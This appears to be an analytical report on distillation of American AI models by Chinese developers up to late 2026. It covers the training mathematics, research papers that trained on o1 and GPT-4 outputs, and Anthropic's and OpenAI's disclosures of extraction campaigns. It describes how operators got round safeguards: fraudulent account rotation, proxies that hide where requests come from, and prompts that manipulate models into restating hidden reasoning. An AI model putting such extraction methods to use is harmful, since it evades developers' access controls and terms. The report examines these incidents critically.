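# OpenAI's and Anthropic's anti-distillation measures and the delay of Chinese AI models

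## What distillation is and why developers use it

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship AI model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, according to a Reuters story published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, the American makers of ChatGPT and Claude, put those safeguards in place. It is uncertain whether the safeguards caused the delay and, if they did, what that would show about Chinese developers' reliance on American models.

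In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The teacher is usually the stronger of the two. The people training the student may be the teacher's own developers, a university group, or a competitor that the developers would rather not give access to.

### Where another model's outputs enter training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a useful one. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour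 more likely.

All of this requires example answers, tasks and scores. Human experts are slow and expensive, but a strong model can supply all three.

The simplest way for a developer to use a teacher model is to send it prompts, save its responses and train the student on the pairs through supervised fine-tuning. If the model works as an agent, a response may be a long record of commands and tool calls. The training data can also include reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, so that the student learns to produce the steps as well as the answer.

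A teacher can also score answers written by the student or another model. The developer may use the scores to discard bad examples before fine-tuning, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which Claude graded answers against a rubric. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a less direct method in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. The developer trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, then rewards the student for responses that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

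Finally, the teacher can write the tasks. Reinforcement learning uses tens of thousands of distinct problems, each with some way to check the result, and a strong model can draft the problems, reference solutions and tests. This is the loosest form of distillation, because the student learns from whether its own attempts pass and need not imitate the teacher's wording or method. Nothing in the procedure obviously limits the student to the teacher's level.

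Developers can easily combine these uses. Anthropic alleges in its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) that Z.ai extracted Claude's reasoning traces and used Claude to judge model outputs, filter training data, and write tasks, solutions and tests.

### The mathematics

Distillation is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name while looking for a way to squeeze a large, slow model (or a committee of models) into one small enough to serve to many users. Their models were classifiers. For each possible class $i$, such a network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

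$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. If the teacher gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training adjusts the student to minimise the cross-entropy between them:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Given a picture of a BMW, a teacher model assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these wrong answers' probabilities gives information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not. Because such probabilities are often too small to influence training, Hinton and his co-authors raised the temperature for both teacher and student while training the student, then set the student's temperature back to 1.

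Their results on handwritten digits illustrate how much this can transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the material used for the transfer. The smaller network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after they corrected one badly set parameter, which they tuned on the test set itself. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

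A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the same method works if the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a study of machine translation, calls this the word-level method. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which the teacher's owner has. A customer who uses the teacher through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, generally gets little more than text.

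Kim and Rush's alternative, the sequence-level method, is much closer to that customer's position. As *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, describes it, the method comes down to two steps: the teacher generates outputs, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary data. (Kim and Rush searched for a high-probability translation, whereas an API typically returns a random sample, but the training step is the same.) For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the student minimises the negative log-probability of each teacher token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

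$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) describes such targets as "one-hot", meaning that all the probability is assigned to the token the teacher wrote.

A small example shows what goes missing. Take the prompt "17 × 24 =" and treat each number as a single token. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.90, with 0.08 for 398 and 0.02 for 418, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With the teacher's full distribution to hand, and natural logarithms, the loss is

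$$-(0.90 \ln 0.60 + 0.08 \ln 0.30 + 0.02 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.60$$

The loss can fall no lower than about 0.38, its value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer of the API sees only "408", so the loss is instead $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and it falls towards zero as the student becomes certain of 408. The student doesn't learn from this answer that the teacher gave 398 four times the probability of 418.

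The customer could estimate the teacher's distribution by asking the same question several hundred times and counting the replies. If the replies are random draws from that distribution, the average of the text-only loss approaches the full loss as the number of draws grows. Learning the distribution through an API is therefore possible but expensive, because it takes so many queries.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

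The same sum shows why traces are useful for training. A student trained on "408" alone has to learn to multiply without being shown how, or memorise the pair. If the teacher's text is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", the student has a target at every step, and each step is easy given the ones before it, which the formula provides by conditioning on $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. Unlike the memorised answer, the procedure also works for 17 × 23. On a hard programming or mathematics problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens, including abandoned attempts and checks, while the answer is a line or two.

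The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls reasoning traces a prime target for competitors but gives no measurement of how much more a trace is worth than a bare answer. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected requests and responses contained little on either subject. Anthropic takes this as a sign that general reasoning transfers and improves performance well beyond the topics collected. The company has an interest in presenting distillation as a serious threat, so its word alone is not enough to establish the size of the effect. It also alleges that developers went to considerable trouble to get Claude's reasoning, which it tries to hide, when they could have settled for the answers, and this would suggest that they thought the reasoning was worth the extra effort.

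### What distillation saves and what it does not

Developers who distill a model can reuse the answers they save. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, an anonymous former Alibaba engineer described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team keeps the useful examples and trains a local system around them. The team can go over those examples several times in one training run and use them again for the next model. Blocking new requests does not stop a competitor from using answers it has already saved.

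This holds for answers, traces and tasks, but much less for judging. In reinforcement learning, the student model keeps producing new attempts, and each needs a new score. A developer that relies on a foreign model for these scores needs continued access to it, unless it trains its own judge on the scores it has already collected. The effect of a block could therefore range from immediate harm to almost none, depending on what the developer was using the teacher for.

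Distillation also saves developers computing power. The teacher model still has to process every prompt, and *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* points out that generating the targets in advance only moves that computation to an earlier stage. But when the teacher is accessed through an API, it runs on its maker's servers, so a Chinese company short of advanced chips is in effect buying a little American computing time with each request. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed distillation among the ways Chinese labs improve their models under compute constraints.

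The larger saving is probably in trial and error, though it is hard to quantify. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, became famous for a training cost of $5.576 million. Gregory Allen explained in his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee in 2025 that this figure covered only the final, successful pretraining run, and left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all of the post-training. A developer that distils can skip some of that experimentation because the teacher's outputs already reflect what its makers learned from theirs. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that copying takes "a fraction" of the original development time and cost.

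The student's developer still has to pretrain a capable model, which it can't do just by buying answers, and then run the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on its own chips. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good the student gets depends partly on how many outputs the developer obtains and partly on how much compute it has for training. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, a claim that suits its support for American export controls but is plausible anyway. A developer that loses access to American models and American chips in the same month will therefore have trouble telling how much each loss slowed it down, and outsiders will find it even harder to tell.

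### The rules and the companies

Distillation does not in itself break any rule. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and the makers of some open models license outsiders to distil them too. AsiaOne's article states that the practice is not illegal. Competitors are restricted mainly by contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a developer in China usually breaks a rule just by using Claude.

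Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher model's developer. OpenAI calls this "adversarial" distillation. Anthropic calls it "illicit" but defines that term more narrowly, as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another. A small team that broke the terms by training on a few thousand saved answers would be distilling without authorisation but would hardly fit Anthropic's definition.

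Four Chinese developers feature most in this report. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has been on the US Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions since January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup, makes the R1 reasoning model, which shocked investors and led to chipmaker Nvidia's record one-day loss, the largest by any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

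## How Chinese developers used American models' answers up to February 2026

Chinese researchers were openly training models on American models' answers well before OpenAI complained about DeepSeek. *DoctorGLM* (2023), for example, describes a Chinese medical chatbot whose makers wanted to use an English dataset. Having ChatGPT translate all of it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so they paid for a translated sample, fine-tuned a small translation model on that, and used the small model to translate at scale.

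Using American models' answers had become ordinary industrial work by November 2026, judging by the more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents behind the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne. Researchers were asking American models for answers, code and solutions to hard problems. Companies had built software to automate this, and specialist workers were preparing material to train smaller Chinese models. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

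The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread but only weak evidence of how much it matters. A company that wanted to hide distillation would be unlikely to describe it in a patent, and people who publish papers about it aren't hiding it. But the papers contain details that are missing from the public arguments about DeepSeek or Moonshot. Three that Reuters picked out identify the teacher model, describe the training data and report test scores.

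### Reasoning from o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI hides that reasoning from users. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University spent the autumn trying to reproduce it. They began with tree search, in which one model explores many solution paths and another points out the mistakes, but this can take a lot of time and computing power. In November, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that it was much easier to ask o1 itself for answers.

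They took olympiad-level mathematics problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, rewrite the solutions in longer and more explicit steps. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on the rewritten solutions to get it used to the format, then fine-tuned it again on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, these long solutions came from the smaller o1-mini, which showed only a summary of its reasoning, and the researchers prompted it to expand the summary.

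The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, the student scored 87.2%, against 85.5% for o1-preview and 90.0% for o1-mini. Huang and colleagues put the win over o1-preview in their subtitle, but the lead on the AIME was only one problem, and the student scored below its teacher, o1-mini, on both tests. The comparison has no score for Qwen2.5-Math-72B before the training, so it is hard to tell how much learning from o1-mini improved the model.

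Another experiment in the paper, the one Reuters describes, does compare the model before and after training. The researchers selected about 5,000 examples that included reflection on earlier steps, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 bilingual pairs. The training material was all mathematics, but the model improved in other areas. Three human experts scored its answers to two sets of 50 general questions, mostly about long-term planning. Its average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. It also became slightly better at rejecting false assumptions in a question. Its factual accuracy did not improve, and on one Chinese test its score fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The researchers blamed this largely on longer reasoning, in which the model sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine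 and made up the results. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0% to 86.5%.

This result, from a dataset of only 10,750 pairs, gives some independent support to Anthropic's claim that reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Part of the gain may come from presentation, though, since human graders tend to like longer and better organised answers.

Huang and colleagues were uneasy about how well distillation had worked. They warned that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, and that groups relying on the method would invest less in computing infrastructure and in their own search and reasoning techniques. Those groups would then fall further behind the companies that had developed such techniques, and need distillation even more. The researchers did not test their claim that a distilled model cannot surpass its teacher, and it applies more to imitation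 than to reinforcement learning. Their concern that groups would underinvest and become dependent on distillation seems harder to dismiss.

They also thought that many others were distilling o1 without admitting it. They scored seven attempts to reproduce the model, including two of their own, on how much each group had disclosed. DeepSeek's R1-Lite got 20 points out of 100 and Moonshot's k0-math got 16, while the distillation paper got 79. A low score is a sign of secrecy but doesn't show that a developer distilled anything. Huang and colleagues said in a footnote that, because of OpenAI's terms, their own distillation was strictly for research and they would not fully disclose it.

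### Alibaba's pipeline

Alibaba made the procedure more systematic. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DistilQwen2.5*, set out to improve small Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). They started from public and in-house collections of instructions and responses, then had large models play four roles:

- writing new instructions of the same type, so that a request to explain Newton's first law might lead to one about Kepler's third
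- rewriting the instructions and responses, with step-by-step reasoning for mathematics, logic and code
- checking the facts in newly written material
- selecting the pairs that would be most useful for training

The pipeline used Alibaba's own Qwen-max for the Chinese text and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the other languages. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation, and that name fits this pipeline well.

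After fine-tuning the students on this text, the team trained them to match the token probabilities of Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models. It used only the ten most likely tokens at each position, since these held nearly all the probability. The table shows the students' scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

| Student's parameters | Original model | After training on text from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen-max | After also matching a larger Qwen model |
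|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.46 | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.69 | 13.30 | 13.69 |
| 3 billion | 17.98 | 20.81 | 20.91 |
| 7 billion | 31.43 | 34.78 | 34.86 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the text. Matching probabilities, which in theory teaches more per example, added less than half a point at every size, but this step came after the text, when the easy improvements may already have been made. An API customer who sees only text therefore may not lose much. The scores don't separate OpenAI's contribution from Qwen-max's, so Alibaba might have done nearly as well using its own model for every language.

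The training ran on a single server with eight A800 chips. Alibaba then publicly released the models and a large processed dataset. Other developers could train on that dataset without sending OpenAI any requests.

### Plans for teams of agents

By February 2026 researchers were also using American models to teach small models how to organise work. In *AgentConductor*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide which AI agents work together on a programming problem, in what order they work and which of them see each other's results. The team came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan.

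They sampled 450 competition problems at three levels of difficulty and had GPT-4o write a plan for each. A program checked whether each plan had the right format, duplicated another, or was too simple or too elaborate for its problem. The researchers then described different kinds of failure in further prompts and collected revised plans. With material from easier problems, this gave them 4,500 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

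In the reinforcement learning that followed, the small model proposed plans and the agents carried them out. The reward depended on whether the resulting code passed its tests and on how economical the plan was, so this stage did not need GPT-4o as a judge. The finished system solved 58.8% of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, compared with 29.8% after fine-tuning alone. With reinforcement learning alone, only 15% of the model's plans were valid, and the researchers gave no accuracy score.

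Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the score, but it barely worked without the examples. These did not necessarily have to come from OpenAI, since GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then and a good Chinese model could probably have written usable plans. Losing access later would also do little harm to a developer working this way, because it needs only a few thousand examples at the start.

None of the three projects produced a flagship model. They show that distillation works and that Chinese companies and universities used it, but the dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic is about the training of much larger models, whose developers have disclosed less.

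### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

That dispute goes back to late 2024. Microsoft's security researchers noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts that they believed were linked to DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked suspicious accounts that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

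Allegations of distillation became public in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that OpenAI had evidence of distillation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI said more cautiously that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025, *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*). It also told the Financial Times that it had found evidence, but offered no proof.

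DeepSeek had written about distillation, but with R1 as the teacher and other developers' open models as the students, which doesn't show where R1's own training data came from. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack and noted that the company's paper described using external data to improve the model. External data could come from almost anywhere, so this is weak evidence for his claim.

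On February 12, 2026, OpenAI made more specific allegations in a memo to the House select committee on China. It alleged that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. Employees had also written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation, according to passages quoted by The News. According to Bloomberg's account of the memo, published in the Taipei Times (2026), the aim was to train the next generation of R1, and OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1 appeared. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary by the Washington think tank FDD, also mentions unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

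If OpenAI is right about the accounts and the code, DeepSeek employees were collecting outputs against OpenAI's wishes. That doesn't establish which model was trained on those outputs or how much it improved.

OpenAI complained about other Chinese developers as well as DeepSeek, and about university labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On the same day, Google reported frequent attempts to extract the capabilities of its Gemini models and attributed them to researchers and private companies "all over the world", without naming any.

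### Anthropic's disclosure

Eleven days later, on February 23, Anthropic put numbers on its own complaint. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's response. The three companies wanted rather different things, by Anthropic's account:

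| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. The Shanghai researchers did something similar with o1-mini, and like them, DeepSeek would have obtained a reconstruction, which need not match the model's hidden reasoning. Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase. DeepSeek's politically sensitive queries were about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the material to train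 its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted fresh answers from the best model available, not just saved ones. A block would do more harm to a developer with that preference than to *AgentConductor*.

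Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, and the one sample prompt in its post is an approximation, so outsiders have to take the attribution and the counts largely on trust. Counting must also have been difficult, because one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

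Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares this estimate with the data used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. The paper concludes that even divided among the three companies, the total was larger by orders of magnitude.

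That claim is too strong because the three companies' shares were very unequal. An equal split would have given each company between 8 and 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, but MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. If the average exchange was equally long for all three, DeepSeek collected roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still be valuable, as the Shanghai experiment with 10,750 pairs suggests. But the headline total mostly reflects MiniMax's exchanges, so it is weak evidence of how far DeepSeek depended on Claude.

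*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the public response as notably sceptical. Commentators pointed to accusations that Anthropic had itself taken other people's work as training data. In September 2025 it had settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. These accusations are a fair reason to withhold sympathy from Anthropic, but they are not evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

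### Z.ai's place in the record

Anthropic did not name Z.ai in February, and OpenAI's complaint centred on DeepSeek. Z.ai may still have been distilling American models by then, because Anthropic described three campaigns it had managed to attribute, did not claim to have found them all, and accused Z.ai later in the year.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, extends the accusation to an earlier period. It lists Z.ai with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, and states that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models "since at least late 2024". That date covers the whole group, so Z.ai may have started later. The summary links DeepSeek's campaigns to R1 and V3 and Alibaba's to the Qwen family, but states only that Z.ai "also engaged" in malicious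 distillation and names no GLM model that benefited. The case that Z.ai relied on American models' answers before February 2026 is therefore much weaker than the case against DeepSeek or MiniMax.

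## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported finding in mid-2026

Anthropic set out its case against Z.ai on September 10, 2026, in the last part of a report on misuse of Claude. It accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude since its February disclosure: Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. Anthropic said all seven had targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. OpenAI published a narrower account at the end of September.

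### Z.ai's alleged pipeline

Anthropic alleges that Z.ai spent ten days in June collecting the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions on who may use the model. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers, so developers that want it have to get the model to restate it in a form they can save. One developer, which Anthropic does not name, tried more than 12,000 ways of doing this. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, and the developer then scaled up the ones that worked.

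Z.ai then had Claude clean the captured traces and put them into a consistent format. Otherwise, the student model would also learn any stray formatting and leftover text from the extraction. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning stage over the ten days.

Anthropic also attributed more than 3 million exchanges in total to Z.ai over the same ten days, and wrote that Z.ai used most of them to clean Claude's reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 770,609, which is only about a quarter of 3 million. Perhaps the smaller number covers only part of the cleaning, or perhaps Z.ai sent several requests for each trace and Anthropic counted them differently.

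The total is therefore a poor measure of how much Z.ai learned. Cleaning up a solution usually takes less ability than finding one, and Z.ai could probably have done much of the cleaning with GLM-5.2, its own strong flagship model at the time, although using Claude saved it from using its own chips. The Taiwanese news article *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (葉, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was fourth in a ranking of language models by the research firm Artificial Analysis.

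Even so, ten days may have been long enough for Z.ai to save a fine-tuning set the size of R1's before Anthropic stopped the campaign. Nathan Lambert's estimate for the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens in each. If the cleaning exchanges were about as long, 770,609 of them held 7 to 19 billion tokens. Each would have contained a trace twice, once as captured and once cleaned, so the finished material might be half that, or about 4 to 10 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning data falls within that range. The lengths are a guess, since cleaning is a different task from the agentic coding that made up much of February's traffic. Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

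Z.ai also allegedly used Claude to judge outputs, filter training data, and write tasks and tests, but Anthropic gives no separate counts for these uses. Separate counts would be useful because losing Claude as a judge during reinforcement learning would have hurt Z.ai far more than losing its help with a fixed dataset.

Anthropic writes that Z.ai "likely" used the outputs throughout its training pipeline. The hedge is appropriate because Anthropic could see the requests sent to its servers but not what Z.ai did with the responses. Anthropic also does not connect the cleaned traces to a particular GLM model.

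Anthropic gives more detail about a later campaign, which it says took place before the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak system. After giving up on Anthropic's more heavily guarded Fable, they had another leading American developer's best model solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers. Claude was therefore mainly a judge in this campaign, and the main teacher was the model of a competitor that Anthropic does not name. Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude would leave out whatever Z.ai collected from that model.

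Anthropic's total for Z.ai is over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days of June and July.

### The other developers and the arithmetic

Anthropic gave totals for five of the seven developers. The daily averages and shares in this table are calculated from Anthropic's figures, counting May to July as 92 full days.

| Developer | Period observed in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Share of the five |
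|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | 80% |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | 6% |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 2% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.2% |

Z.ai's daily average was close to Moonshot's. Moonshot's total is almost seven times as large because Anthropic's figure for it covers a longer period, three months. Z.ai's total is also small compared with Alibaba's traffic, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a single day, not much less than everything Anthropic attributed to Z.ai.

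Outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai did on the other 75 days of those three months. If it made no exchanges on those days, it averaged only about 37,000 a day over the whole period. If all five developers had kept up their observed pace for 92 days, Z.ai would have made about 18 million exchanges, or nearly 7% of the total. Anthropic does not explain why it chose 17 days for Z.ai and 14 for another developer. A short period could mean that the campaign was short, that Anthropic caught it quickly, or that Anthropic could identify the traffic only for that long.

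The number of exchanges also varied a lot around the average of 200,000 a day. If the ten days in June fall within the 17-day period, Z.ai made about 300,000 exchanges a day during those ten days and about 60,000 a day during the other seven. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate a yearly figure from the busiest part of a campaign.

Alibaba collected reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering and other long tasks, and Anthropic links this material to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and to advance its research on model architecture.

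Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, using 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies allegedly saved exchanges for training and extracted Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic claims only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of what it passed on, so Moonshot may have used some of the exchanges only to serve customers and not to train its Kimi models.

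Many of the requests contained private information, including live passwords and surveillance footage. The Chinese business outlet Caixin put this in the headline of its article on the report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Xiaomi instead saved conversations between its customers and its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training examples. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to customers.

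SenseTime's training material included transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect users' exchanges with those models. There is no total number of exchanges for either developer, and a total might mislead because a developer can, like SenseTime, train on Claude's answers without sending Anthropic any requests.

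Comparing totals is therefore a poor way to judge reliance. Estimating how far GLM depended on Claude would require knowing how much of the training data came from Claude, what it was for, and how well the model would have done without it. Anthropic either lacks this information for Z.ai or has not published it. The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless concluded in their September advisory that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the six companies' campaigns made distillation the "critical core" of their development. That does not follow, since heavy reliance could produce large numbers of exchanges, but so could cheap access and a habit of using it for everything.

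Anthropic's own figures have also changed. 葉 reported that on June 10 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee that operators linked to Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average at least 2.2 million a day from June 6 onwards, more than three times its earlier pace. This is possible, given the peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The September accusation doesn't contradict the June one, since it covers a partly different period, but each total depends on which accounts Anthropic has assigned to whom.

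### OpenAI's campaign in July

OpenAI's disclosure was much smaller in scale and vaguer about who was responsible. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, OpenAI's term for a model's record of working through a task, which the company withholds from users. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing this reasoning. They did not break the company's encryption or get into its databases.

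The activity began at a low level on July 1 and grew slowly, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

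This comes to four requests per user over the two days. By contrast, if the 273 accounts in Z.ai's alleged operation accounted for all of the 3 million exchanges in June, each one averaged about 1,100 a day, or one every 80 seconds around the clock.

OpenAI and Anthropic counted different things, so their figures do not show that developers took far less from OpenAI. OpenAI counted requests that matched one method of extraction, during the busiest two days it described, whereas Anthropic counted everything it attributed to a developer, including grading and cleaning. OpenAI's figures leave out any developer that asked its models ordinary questions and saved the visible answers. 16,000 long reasoning traces would also be a useful dataset, larger than the bilingual set that Huang and colleagues used in Shanghai.

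OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. It did not attribute the rest and was unsure whether all of it was related. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in the post, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

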